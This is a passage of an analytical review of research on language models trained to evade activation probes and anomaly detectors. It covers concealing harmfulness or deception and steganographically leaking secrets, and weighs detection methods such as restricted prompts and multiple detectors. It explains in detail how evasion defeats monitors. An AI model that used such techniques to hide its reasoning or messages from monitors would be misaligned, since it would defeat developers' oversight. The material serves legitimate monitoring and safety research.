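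Gupta and Jenner used the same grader during training, so a high score from it isn't independent evidence of a good answer. They also ran MT-Bench, a general test of how well models follow instructions in conversation. Removing refusals had lowered the models' scores, but training the models to evade then left those scores almost unchanged or raised them slightly. This shows that the training did no broad damage. But MT-Bench consists of ordinary requests, so it doesn't measure how much worse a model performs when it hides a concept during a task that depends on it.

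### What a reader of the answers could have noticed

The trained model used far more HTML tags, punctuation and numbers than the original. Gupta and Jenner put the difference in frequency between these tokens and others at two orders of magnitude. Someone with many answers from each model could have spotted the change without access to activations, perhaps just by counting HTML tags.

A reader who had only the trained model's answers would find the change harder to detect, because many harmless answers contain lists and tags. The researchers compared the frequencies only with the original model's, so it isn't clear whether the control model, trained without the probe, changed in the same way.

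In this experiment, though, the answers were openly harmful, so a reader could identify them without noticing the formatting. Both the grader and probes on another model detected the harmful content. Gupta and Jenner fed answers from probe-evading versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 to Qwen 2.5 and applied probes trained on Qwen's own activations. The Llama 2 answers lowered recall in Qwen's early layers but left it essentially unchanged in the middle and late layers. The Llama 3 answers barely changed recall in any layer.

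This is surprising if 70% of the evasion came from the wording. The answers probably contained tokens that the original probe happened to score low but a probe on another model did not. In an online summary of the study by Gupta and Jenner, Gupta calls the method "not a particularly smart way of evading probes". A developer could therefore run a suspect model's answers through a second model and probe that. Nobody in this study optimised a model against both probes, so the result doesn't show whether this would catch a model trained to evade both. The approach would also help less with deception, because a lie may look like any other sentence to a reader who doesn't know the facts.

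Other tests point to the importance of wording too. The trained model evaded the probe on several families of jailbreak, but not on those that used long conversations with many earlier assistant replies. The trained model hadn't written those replies, so it had less control over the text the probe averaged. (Gupta and Jenner also point out that they hadn't trained it on long conversations.)

To test whether a probe could still detect harmfulness, the researchers trained another version of the model that evaded only when a particular cue was present. A new probe trained on this model's activations without the cue did only slightly better than the old one. But when the researchers replaced part of the probe's training data with evading answers, its recall rose, levelling off once those answers made up 5% of the data. The activations still contained information about harmfulness, but training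 a probe to find it required examples of the evasion, as in the repeated contest that Bailey and colleagues ran.

The probe's scores for that version also changed when it wasn't evading. Without the cue, the probe still caught most harmful answers, usually more than 95%, but their scores had moved towards those of harmless answers. A developer who kept the full distribution of scores could have seen this shift before recall fell. It is uncertain whether the shift is specific to evasion, because other kinds of training might also move the scores.

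Taufeeque and colleagues criticise earlier experiments on evasion as artificial, and Gupta and Jenner present their own as a stress test of probes. A model under less direct pressure might not develop such obvious habits.

### Hiding concepts the model had not practised on

McGuinness and colleagues fine-tuned models to hide harmless concepts, such as HTML and Finnish, from probes when given a cue, then tested whether the models could also hide deception and harmfulness. They used four open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Because evasion depends on the cue, the researchers could compare the same weights with and without evasion.

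McGuinness and colleagues trained the deception and harmfulness probes afterwards, on the finished models without the cue, so these probes played no part in the models' training. At a 1% false positive rate, recall on both concepts dropped substantially in all four models when the cue was present. These results appear only as plots, but the researchers give figures for a related experiment, in which a model trained to hide eight languages was tested on ten others. Recall on those ten fell from over 90% to under 25%.

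The cue did not lower probe recall on a model without the training. It slightly improved the recall of one deception probe, perhaps because it drew attention to the deception. So the drop in recall on the trained models comes from what they learned, not from the added words alone.

The evasion was also selective. In the main case study, on Gemma 2 9B, the cue for biology lowered the biology probe's score by 100% and left the deception probe's score unchanged. A developer who checked a few unrelated probes would therefore find them working normally. The evasion was less selective between closely related concepts, and the cue for German lowered the Finnish probe's score by 88%. If this happens generally, a developer might notice related probes failing together, though only on text where the related concept is plainly present.

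McGuinness and colleagues tested stronger monitors, which either averaged the scores of linear probes at four or eight layers or used a neural-network or attention probe. All of these kept more recall than a single linear probe, but the model still substantially lowered the recall of even the eight-layer ensemble and the attention probe. Activations changed most around layer 12, where the original probe was, and less at layers further away. That would explain why averaging over layers helps, since some of the probes read activations that evasion has altered less.

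The attention probes had held up against Gupta and Jenner's models. A plausible reason for the difference is that those models relied heavily on diluting the text, and an attention probe can still give the relevant tokens more weight. The models in *Neural Chameleons* changed the activations themselves, which attention probes depend on as much as other probes do.

### Benchmark changes

McGuinness and colleagues call the loss of general ability negligible, or minimal in the abstract of the conference version of *Neural Chameleons*. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma model scored about the same with and without the cue on MMLU, which tests knowledge across many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Results on several other benchmarks were similarly stable.

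The researchers also tested a version of this model that still had its ordinary safety training. This version did slightly worse on most benchmarks when the cue was present. The largest drop was 7.6%, on SocialIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about social situations. Scores rose a little on one set of easy science questions and didn't change on another benchmark.

A 7.6% drop is rather large to call negligible, but it is the worst of a whole set of results, and one or two poor results are expected by chance. The cue is also an extra sentence unrelated to the question, so it could distract a model that isn't evading anything. There is no comparison with a model that lacks the evasion training, tested on the same benchmark with the cue added, so the drop can't be attributed to evasion.

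Like MT-Bench, these benchmarks are a weak test for an obfuscation tax because answering a mathematics problem involves little or no deception to hide, whereas the SQL task required the hidden concept. The closest check in *Neural Chameleons* measured the likelihood the model assigned to existing deceptive and harmful texts, with and without the cue. The likelihoods were similar, so the model could still produce such text while evading. But likelihood is weak evidence of whether a model can carry out a difficult deception correctly.

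The effects of training are much harder to detect in these models' text than in the text from Gupta and Jenner's models. The researchers looked at samples and found them coherent and responsive, including answers to harmful requests. They don't report a count of word types like the one that revealed the HTML tags, so the style may have changed in subtler ways.

### Eleven components instead of 39

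The clearest candidate for a signature is in the geometry of the activations. McGuinness and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along these directions, from largest to smallest, the first k components hold this share of the total:

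share = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₖ) / (sum of all the λ)

The researchers recorded activations at layer 12 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and analysed the evading and normal sets separately. Eleven components accounted for more than 90% of the variance during evasion, compared with 39 normally. The researchers conclude that the model moves its activations into a low-dimensional subspace, away from the region where the probe would fire. Consistent with this, the average shift at layer 12 pointed against the harmfulness probe's direction.

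The number of directions needed to hold 90% of the variance could drop because evading activations lose much of their usual variety, as "low-dimensional" suggests, or because they gain variation in one direction. For example, if 50 directions each have a variance of 2, it takes 45 of them to hold 90% of the total of 100. If the activations also vary in a new direction with a variance of 400, the total is 500, and the new direction plus 25 of the old ones hold 90%. The count falls from 45 to 26, although the activations vary just as much in all 50 old directions. A large shift that varies in strength from one answer to another could produce this effect. Comparing the variances themselves, and not just their shares of the total, would show which explanation is right.

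The cue itself might also make the activations more alike, because it adds nearly the same sentence to every evading prompt. McGuinness and colleagues checked that the cue didn't lower recall in the original model, but they don't report the number of components for that model with the cue. The finding comes from one layer of one model.

### From a measurement to a detector

This compression is a possible signature of evasion, but searches found no published detector that uses it. McGuinness and colleagues suggest building a monitor for such signs of evasion but leave it to future work.

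An ordinary unusual-activation detector might not pick it up, because it examines one point at a time, whereas compression is a property of a whole set. With normal activations that have average μ and covariance Σ, and evading ones that have average μ′ and covariance Σ′, the average squared Mahalanobis distance of the evading activations is:

average D² = tr(Σ⁻¹Σ′) + (μ′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ′ − μ)

The first term measures how widely the evading activations spread compared with normal ones, and compression tends to shrink it. In that term, tr adds up the entries on a table's diagonal. The second term measures how far the activations' average has moved, so a shift increases it.

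For example, if normal activations consist of two independent numbers, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their average D² is 2. If evading activations vary only along the first number, with the same average and standard deviation, their average D² is 1, so the detector would score them as more ordinary than normal text. If they also move 4 units along the second number, the average rises to 17 and the detector would have a good chance of catching them. McGuinness and colleagues don't report the size of the shift in these units, so their results don't show which case applies. The closest later test, in *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), used a detector based on how unusual activations are, but it used a different model and didn't measure compression.

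A detector for compression would have to compare the spread of many activations with that of a reference set, so it would flag a model or a batch of conversations, not a single answer. The reference set would need a similar mix of topics, because activations from the conversations of a customer who only asks for German translations would probably vary less than those from the general public's, even without evasion.

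*Neural chameleons can't hide from activation oracles*, a forum post, reports a small informal replication on models of this kind. It used a different second detector, an "oracle" language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The results were more mixed than the title suggests. On Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, the oracle lost accuracy during evasion, but less than the probes did. On Gemma 3 with 27 billion, it lost more than the probes, and the model was also worse at hiding concepts it hadn't been trained to hide. For some concepts the oracle's false positive rate was over 25%, compared with the 1% used in the main study. The post describes the project as messy and warns against relying on it. The replication also didn't measure whether the activations were compressed.

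The missing test of compression is fairly simple. Researchers could give the same questions to an evading model, the original model with the same cue, and several models with harmless fine-tuning, then count the components in each. If the count fell only in the evading model, they could set a threshold using the harmless models and measure how often it detects new evading models, including some trained to keep their activations spread out.

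## A model that learns from a monitor's verdicts, and a detector of unusual activations

Lyons Keenan and colleagues reported in September 2026 that a small fine-tune let a language model lower a probe's score after seeing the probe's verdicts on earlier responses. A detector of unusual activations caught almost every response in which the model did this, but it caught none after the researchers trained the model against that detector too.

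The main model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The researchers tested it on probes for 10 concepts absent from its training, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). At its threshold, each probe flagged 1% of texts about other concepts. For each concept, the researchers made the model output 100 texts that clearly expressed it, regardless of what the model would have written itself. The models that Gupta and Jenner trained wrote their own answers, but this one couldn't change the wording, so any drop in recall had to come from the activations.

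Average recall of probes for concepts the model was hiding fell from 100% to 4% (95% confidence interval 0.5% to 10%). Recall for deception was 2% or less in each of three training runs. On three other models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, average recall fell to between 0% and 12%. Probes for concepts the model wasn't hiding mostly kept working, with an average recall of 91%.

Another of the models, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, lowered its probe scores further than evasion required. The probes' AUROC was 0.02, meaning that evading texts scored lower than texts about other concepts roughly 98% of the time. A developer who flagged very low scores as well as high ones might have caught some of the evading texts, depending on how far their scores fell below the usual range.

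None of the four models evaded the probes without fine-tuning. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, found a similar result in eight open models without such training. Each model had to repeat a fixed sentence and received a monitor's score after every turn. On average over six monitors, no model learned to lower the score, and one learned to raise it by about a point out of 100. At least for now, a developer would therefore have to train models of this size to produce the evasion that Lyons Keenan and colleagues studied. Both groups tested fairly small models, and larger ones may have more control over their activations.

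### What the unusual-activation detector caught

The detector learned what normal activations look like from the original model and scored each response by its Mahalanobis distance from normal. The researchers set the threshold using the original model's responses in the same kind of conversation, so the format alone couldn't trigger it. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector flagged 99.3% of the evading responses and 0.8% of the original model's. The median squared distance of the evading responses was 6.1 times the normal one, so they were typically about 2.5 times as far from the average as normal responses.

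In the grid of evaded and tested detectors, this is a strong case of collateral sensitivity. Bailey and colleagues had found only that their unusual-activation detector kept working after an input evaded a probe. Here the detector almost never fired on the original model, whose texts expressed the same concepts, but almost always fired during evasion. It was responding to the evasion, and a developer couldn't have used it to identify which concept the model was hiding.

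The comparison isn't quite ideal because the original model had no fine-tuning. A model with a similar amount of harmless training might also have had unusual activations in these conversations. That seems unlikely to explain most of the effect, since the fine-tuned model's activations differed little from the original's outside these conversations.

The researchers then included the detector in the training of another model. The detector had previously caught nearly all evading responses, but it flagged 0% of this model's. The probes' recall stayed at about zero, so there was no sign that the model had become worse at evading them.

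The median squared distance of the new activations from the average was only 0.33 times that of ordinary responses, so they lay unusually close to the average. A detector with a lower threshold as well as an upper one might catch this, but Lyons Keenan and colleagues didn't try one. If activations followed a bell curve in 4,096 independent directions (the number of activations per layer in this model), nearly all normal texts would have a squared distance within 7% of the mean squared distance, and a value of a third would stand out. Real activations are much less regular, so whether a lower threshold would work depends on how often ordinary responses come this close to the average. Training against a two-sided detector could also teach a model to produce activations at the normal distance instead of the smallest one.

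Image classifiers offer a close parallel. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), detection by Mahalanobis distance fell from 100% to 0% once the attacker took the detector into account, while at least 99% of attacks still succeeded. The attack worked equally well on a second detector that was fitted to different data and that the attacker had not optimised against. Keeping a detector's exact parameters secret may therefore give little protection if an attacker knows what kind of detector it is.

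A detector that reads every layer might be harder to evade. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tested one on models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The detector caught 100% of triggered inputs when the attacker trained the model to evade it under moderate pressure. Stronger pressure led to only partial evasion, and only in some of the attacks. The paper's explanation is that a signal is hard to suppress in all layers at once. However, the detector's threshold aimed at a 10% false positive rate, ten times the rate that Lyons Keenan and colleagues allowed, and the models didn't also have to evade a probe.

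Some evidence suggests that a change concentrated at one layer made the evasion easier to detect. In the first evading model, activations changed most, relative to their ordinary variation, at layer 24 of 32, the layer the probes read. Lyons Keenan and colleagues expect that a model that learned to evade probes without being trained against them would show a more even change across layers, making it harder to detect.

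### Whether evasion needs a large shift

The researchers measured the change in activations by comparing the same text in the same conversation when the model raised the probe's score and when it lowered the score. The edit is the difference between the average activations in these two conditions. Its cosine similarity with the probe's direction measures how well the model aimed the edit.

| Measurement | First evading model | Model also trained against the detector |
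|---|---|---|
| Size of the edit | 20.3 | 8.7 |
| Cosine similarity with the probe's direction | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Movement along the probe's direction | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| Movement at right angles to it | 19.4 | 8.0 |

The last two rows can be calculated from the first two, but only approximately, because the similarity is an average over many texts. Movement along the probe's direction is the size of the edit times the cosine similarity, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the movement perpendicular to it.

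In the first model, about 8% of the edit's squared length lay along the probe's direction, and the rest had no effect on the score. After the extra training, the part along the probe's direction shrank by 43% and the rest by 59%. The edit then had a length of 8.7, but an edit of length 3.4 entirely along the probe's direction would have changed the score by the same amount.

So the first model's large displacement came mostly from imprecise changes to its activations, and evading the probe didn't require it. Activations have to move somewhat along the probe's direction, because the score must fall below the threshold. But texts about other concepts already score below it, so a model can lower a score into that range without producing activations that are unusual overall, as the second model evidently did.

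These sizes compare raising the score with lowering it, so part of the decrease from 20.3 to 8.7 could be because the model got worse at raising it. The detector's results don't have this problem, because they use only the responses in which the model lowered the score.

### Other kinds of probe, and new ones

Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained separate models to evade three kinds of probe (linear probes, small neural networks and attention probes) and tested each model on all three. Every model strongly evaded the kind it had trained against but evaded the other two much less. A developer who combined different kinds of probe would therefore have caught many of the responses.

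This protection may not extend to other evading models. The original model already made a small edit in roughly the right direction, but it was too weak to evade any probe. When the researchers enlarged the edit, it fooled all three kinds of probe at about the same strength. They conclude that the training produced the specialisation, and that a model that learned to evade probes in some other way might evade every kind at once.

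The researchers trained new linear probes on the fine-tuned model's activations when it wasn't evading, to test whether the old probes had failed only because they had learned from the original model's activations. The new probes were about as accurate as the old ones on ordinary responses (0.996 against 0.998), but their recall on evading responses was only 14.6%, with a wide margin of error (plus or minus 13.4 points). That is better than the earlier 4%, but still far too low to rely on.

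Probes trained on labelled examples of evasion did much better, with a recall of 98.6%. The positive examples were evading responses that expressed the concept, and the negative examples were evading responses about other concepts. Because the model was evading in both sets, the probes couldn't succeed just by detecting evasion, so the activations must still have contained information about the concept.

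Another measurement in the study suggests how. When the researchers replaced the text at the end of a conversation, the direction of the edit hardly changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. If an edit lowers the scores of all texts by a similar amount, the gap between them stays about the same. Suppose texts about physics normally score 5, other texts score 0, and the threshold is 3. An edit that lowers every score by 6 gives −1 and −6. The old threshold would then miss the physics texts, but a threshold of −3 would separate the two groups again. This example is simplified, and the new probes could also have found other directions.

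A developer can't easily turn this into a working monitor. To train such a probe, she needs responses in which the model is known to be expressing the concept while hiding it. If she can already identify those, she has caught the evasion by some other means, which is why the researchers leave this defence outside their threat model. She can't rely on the existing monitor to label conversations for her either, because it would mark the evading responses as harmless and the new probe would learn the same mistake.

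She could instead make her own evading models and label their responses, since she would know what they were hiding. But the 98.6% comes from training and testing on the same model's evasion, so we can't tell from it whether her probe would work on a model that had learned to evade differently.

### The arithmetic of two detectors

Suppose a developer uses two detectors and investigates a response if either one flags it. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss is the product of the separate chances. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, give the combined recall for two medical tests with recalls r₁ and r₂ as:

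combined recall = r₁ + (1 − r₁) × r₂

Two detectors that each catch 80% independently would together catch 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 96%. If each also falsely flags 1% of harmless responses, again independently, the pair flags 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of them, or nearly 20,000 in a million.

Böttcher and colleagues warn that real test results may be correlated. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, uses a formula that allows for this:

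combined recall = 1 − [(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) + c]

Here c is the covariance between the two tests' results among true cases. It is positive if the tests tend to miss the same cases and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. If the two 80% detectors always missed the same cases, c would be 0.16 and combined recall would stay at 80%. If they never missed the same case, c would be −0.04 and together they would catch every true case. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) also note that negative correlation among true cases raises the recall of such a pair, in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*.

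Collateral sensitivity can produce exactly this kind of negative correlation. The table applies the recalls from Lyons Keenan and colleagues to invented groups of 500 responses that all express the monitored concept:

| Group of 500 responses | Flagged by the probe | Flagged by the unusual-activation detector | Flagged by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evasion | 500 | 4 | 500 |
| Evasion of the probe only | 20 | 497 | 497 |
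| Evasion of both detectors | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a developer monitors the first two groups together, her probe catches 52% of the 1,000 responses and her unusual-activation detector catches 50%. If the two were independent, she would expect them to catch 76% between them. They catch 997 of the 1,000, because nearly all the responses that the probe misses are in the group that the unusual-activation detector catches.

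With an adaptive evader, the third group replaces the second. The pair now catches 500 of 1,000 responses, all of which the probe would have caught alone, and the second detector adds only false alarms. The formula for independent misses still gives the correct combined recall of zero for the third group, but only if the developer enters the new recalls. If she uses the 4% and 99.3% she measured earlier, it gives 99.3%.

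The same mistake gets worse with more detectors. Five detectors that each miss 20% of cases independently would together miss about 1 in 3,000, but they could miss every case if a model can evade all five at once. Multiplying the miss rates is reasonable for a fixed set of responses if the misses are independent, but it can't predict how well the detectors will do after a model has adapted to them.

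### Benchmark scores and the forced text

To check whether fine-tuning had made the models less capable, the researchers asked the original and fine-tuned models benchmark questions at the end of the same kind of conversation. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge. The margins are standard errors.

| Benchmark | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Difference in points |
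|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.0% | 63.6% | −1.4 ± 2.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 35.3% | 35.2% | −0.1 ± 2.1 |
| GSM8K | 76.1% | 77.9% | +1.7 ± 1.6 |
| TriviaQA | 64.2% | 60.8% | −3.4 ± 2.2 |

These differences are all smaller than two standard errors, so they could all be due to chance. On GSM8K, the conversation itself had a larger effect, lowering the original model's score from 83.5% to 76.1%. A developer who compared an evading model's score in such a conversation with an ordinary benchmark result could easily mistake this drop for an obfuscation tax.

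The benchmarks would also have understated any loss of performance from evasion. About half of the conversations included an instruction to raise the probe's score, so the model did not need to evade it. As with the benchmarks in *Neural Chameleons*, the questions had no particular connection to the concept that the probe detected. The study also gives benchmark results only for the first evading model, so if evading both detectors lowers performance more than evading one, the results would not show the additional loss in the second model.

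Forcing the text isolates the change in activations very well, but it leaves a larger gap because the model never had to plan a deception or write a difficult answer while evading. Lyons Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed agent would have to evade and carry out its own behaviour at the same time. They expect such an agent might evade more easily, because it could also change what it writes. But it might also do the task worse, and their experiment can't show which effect is larger.

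The nearest evidence on hard tasks comes from Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*. They asked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, without special training, to think about an unrelated concept while it solved algebra problems. Accuracy ranged from 96% on the easiest of five difficulty levels to 11% on the hardest, and thinking about the concept made no detectable difference to it at any level. The effect of thinking about the concept on the activations weakened slightly as the problems got harder, and on the hardest ones it was no longer clearly above zero.

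This suggests that a model can deliberately change its activations in some ways during demanding work without doing the work worse. But adding an irrelevant concept is probably easier than hiding a necessary one. The model could solve the algebra without the extra concept, whereas a model that hides a deception still has to keep track of what is true and what it has claimed.

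## Hidden messages that become readable again under restricted prompts

A model that leaks a secret through its answers has to use the secret as it writes, so it can't evade a probe by discarding the information. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) trained five open models to conceal a secret in ordinary-looking text, then trained them further so that probes could not recover the secret from their activations. The probes failed on varied prompts but worked again when the prompts all had nearly the same wording.

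The study concerns models that someone has tampered with before release so that they hide messages in their answers, a technique called steganography. A bank might run such an open model on its own computers to keep confidential data from leaving them. The model's published answers could still carry a password from a confidential prompt to an outsider who knows how to decode them. The study used 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, Ministral and Qwen3, and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Phi-4. Each secret had four characters, which allows about 81 million possibilities.

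### Detection before and after evasion

The probes in this study are trained to reconstruct the secret rather than give a yes-or-no verdict. Each secret is represented by a fixed list of numbers, which the probe predicts from the activations recorded while the model writes its answer. The score is the average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between the predicted and true lists on examples the probe hasn't seen.

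A developer can get labelled examples for this by putting secrets into the prompts herself. She fits a new probe to each model she examines and another to the base model, the version without any of this training. She needs this comparison because the base model's prompt also contains the secret, so its activations contain some trace of the secret even though the model leaks nothing. In an earlier study, *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) found that probes recovered the secret up to 33% more accurately from message-hiding models than from base models. The researchers expected that special training might defeat such probes.

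Before the evasion training, a linear probe flagged four of the five models, missing the larger Qwen3, and a small neural network flagged all but Llama. After the training, neither flagged any of the five, even though the neural network was not used in the training, so the models showed cross-resistance between two kinds of probe. This evasion was also more thorough than what Lyons Keenan and colleagues found, since probes trained on labelled examples of their model's evasion recovered the concept almost every time.

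However, the detection rule made evasion fairly easy. The researchers measured four layers spread through each model and set each layer's threshold so that the base model would exceed it 5% of the time. They flagged a model only if its scores at all four layers exceeded the thresholds, so a model with very abnormal scores at three layers and a normal score at the fourth would count as evading.

Westphal and colleagues chose this rule to avoid false alarms about innocent models. They point out that a developer could instead flag a model if any layer, or most layers, looked abnormal, but they don't report the verdicts under those rules. If the layers' false alarms were independent, the rules would compare as follows:

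| Layers that must look abnormal | Base models falsely flagged |
|---|---|
| All four | 0.0006% |
| At least three | 0.05% |
| At least one | 18.5% |

Layers of the same model are not independent, so the real false-alarm rates for the stricter rules are probably higher. The thresholds also don't account for shifts caused by harmless fine-tuning. Still, a three-layer rule might have caught some of the evading models with few false alarms.

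In the plots, the linear probe's scores fall towards the threshold across the measured layers, so the evasion wasn't confined to one layer. The evidence for the neural network is weaker, because its failure to flag a model shows only that at least one layer looked normal. Making the network much larger changed little for four of the models, but the largest versions detected the evading Phi-4.

### Benchmark losses

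Each model before evasion training is a useful comparison because it already hid messages but did not evade the probes. The researchers tested the versions from before and after this training on six benchmarks, including MMLU and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. All changes below are in percentage points relative to the base model.

| Model | Average change before evasion | Average change after evasion | Further loss | GSM8K change before evasion | GSM8K change after evasion |
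|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | −1.5 | −2.7 | 1.2 | −3.7 | −5.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | −3.7 | −5.4 | 1.7 | −0.5 | −8.5 |
| Ministral, 8 billion | −6.4 | −8.3 | 1.9 | −11.8 | −19.1 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | −1.3 | −1.6 | 0.3 | −1.6 | −2.2 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.6 |

In every model, more than half of the average loss occurred before the evasion training. The further loss in the two larger models is small enough that it could easily be noise, so a developer could not use it to detect evasion.

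The three smaller models lost most on arithmetic, which also accounts for most of the further loss in Llama and Ministral. Their GSM8K scores dropped by another 8.0 and 7.3 points, while their scores on the other five benchmarks dropped by another 0.5 and 0.9 points on average. The larger models lost most on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. That loss was slightly larger before the evasion training, so evasion doesn't explain it.

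The drop in arithmetic resembles the result on database queries, where evasion also reduced accuracy on a task that needs several correct steps. But like the benchmarks in *Neural Chameleons*, these tests did not require the models to hide anything, so they measure only lasting side effects of the training. Any additional training might have had similar effects, and the study has no control model given the same amount of further training without pressure to evade.

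The models got no worse at the hidden task after the evasion training. The share of answers from which someone with the key could recover the entire secret rose from 38–62% to 58–79%. The researchers had deliberately stopped the earlier training before the models became very reliable, so the rise doesn't show that evasion helped. They attribute it to the stronger feedback in the later training. A model trained for equally long without having to evade might have become even more reliable.

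### A secret bit combined with a wording bit

Westphal and colleagues propose that the evading models hide the secret by combining it with incidental features of the prompt's wording.

Let S be a secret bit, and let N be a bit for the wording of the prompt, such as 0 for a question and 1 for a command. S and N are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose that part of the model's activations contains a bit R = S XOR N (exclusive or), which is 1 if S and N differ and 0 if they are the same.

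| Secret S | Wording N | Activation R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whether R is 0 or 1, the secret is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a probe that reads only R can do no better than guess. The wording alone doesn't help either, but someone who knows both R and N can work out the secret exactly.

If the developer sends only questions, N is always 0 and R equals S, so a probe can read the secret directly. If she sends only commands, R is always the opposite of S, and a new probe can learn to reverse it. Partly restricting the wording also helps, because if 90% of her prompts are questions, R will match the secret 90% of the time.

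In information theory, I(S; R) is the number of bits that R reveals about S. The information that appears only when R and N are combined is called synergy:

synergy = I(S; R and N together) − I(S; R) − I(S; N)

In the example with equal numbers of questions and commands, this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit, so all the information about the secret comes from the combination.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, warn that this subtraction can confuse synergy with redundancy, which is information that each variable provides separately. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) separates redundancy, synergy, and the information unique to each variable. Here, N reveals nothing about the secret on its own, so N and R have no redundant information about it and the subtraction measures only synergy.

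### The theorems

Westphal and colleagues extend this reasoning from two bits to a model's activations. They divide the activations at a layer into N, which depends only on incidental wording in the prompt, and R, which is everything else. C is the visible content of the answer.

Two further quantities measure uncertainty about the secret in bits. H(S | C) is the uncertainty for someone who knows only the content, and δ is the most that can remain for someone who decodes the answer, so it is 0 for a perfect decoder.

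Their first theorem applies to a model that evades perfectly, meaning that R looks exactly as it would in the base model for the same content, whatever the secret is. It gives a minimum for the synergy:

synergy ≥ H(S | C) − δ

In the proof, the activations determine the answer, and the answer reveals the secret to within δ bits, so R and N together must contain at least H(S | C) − δ bits about the secret. Under perfect evasion, R alone contains no information about the secret, and neither does N, because the prompt's wording doesn't depend on it. All of the information must therefore lie in the combination of R and N.

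A random choice among 81 million secrets has about 26.3 bits of uncertainty. If the content gives no hint of the secret and the decoder is perfect, the combination must contain all 26.3 bits.

The other theorem covers what happens when a developer restricts the wording. Let η be the most uncertainty that can remain about N once R and C are known. Then R must reveal at least this much about the secret:

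information in R ≥ H(S | C) − δ − η

If the right-hand side is above zero, the model can't evade perfectly and still deliver the message. With the 26.3-bit secret, a perfect decoder and 10 bits of remaining variation in wording, at least 16.3 bits must be readable from R. The reason is much the same as in cryptography, where a short random key can't fully conceal a longer random message.

The two-bit example follows the same formula. When 90% of prompts are questions, the wording has only 0.47 bits of uncertainty left, so R must reveal at least 0.53 bits of the secret, and it reveals exactly that much.

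### The restricted-prompt test

The researchers restricted the wording with a sentence template for requesting help, changing only the words for the action and the object. Each batch had 2,000 prompts. Between 250 and all 2,000 of them used the template, and the rest were varied. For each batch, the researchers fitted new probes to the evading model and to its base model.

As the share of restricted prompts grew, the probes recovered more of the secret from the evading models. All five models' scores were clearly separated from the base model's with both the linear probe and the neural network. The study plots these scores but doesn't report recall. The result is more convincing because a model is flagged only if it looks abnormal at every measured layer.

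A probe would have nothing to find if the models had stopped leaking secrets on these prompts. The researchers checked this by measuring how often someone with the key could recover the whole secret:

| Evading model | Varied prompts | Restricted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Ministral, 8 billion | 79.2% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 68.3% | 66.1% |
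| Phi-4, 14 billion | 58.2% | 52.3% |

The largest drop was about 6 points, so the models were still hiding messages while the probes detected them.

Prompts can also be restricted too much. When the researchers kept everything in the prompt the same except the secret, probes could recover a lot about the secret from the base models too, because even a faint trace is easy to find when nothing else varies. A high probe score under restricted prompts is therefore not enough to identify a message-hiding model, and the developer has to compare it with the base model's score on the same prompts.

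An auditor needs the base model and a reason to suspect that the model under audit leaks this kind of secret, but she doesn't need to know how it encodes its messages. The method suits audits before deployment better than monitoring real conversations, because she can't control how users word their requests.

### A shared cause for evasion and weakness

This is the closest match so far to the mechanism behind collateral sensitivity. In *Bacterial evolution of antibiotic hypersensitivity*, Lázár, Singh and colleagues (2013) found a similar connection in *E. coli* that had become resistant to aminoglycoside antibiotics such as kanamycin. An electrochemical gradient across the cell's inner membrane helps these drugs enter. Mutations that weaken the gradient let in less of the drug, but they also weaken the pumps that use it to expel other antibiotics. The resistant bacteria therefore became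 more sensitive to several of these other antibiotics, whose minimum inhibitory concentrations typically fell 2- to 10-fold.

To test the explanation, Lázár and colleagues inserted one of these mutations into ordinary bacteria. The mutation weakened the gradient, gave mild resistance to aminoglycosides and increased sensitivity to other drugs. Westphal and colleagues likewise changed the supposed cause, variation in wording, and observed the effect their theory predicted. If their theory is right, the evading models hide the secret by making its form depend on the wording, and this same dependence exposes the secret when the wording stops varying.

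Lyons Keenan and colleagues found a clearer rise in recall with their unusual-activation detector, but training against the detector removed that rise. The theorems suggest that the weakness to restricted prompts is harder to remove, because hiding the message creates it.

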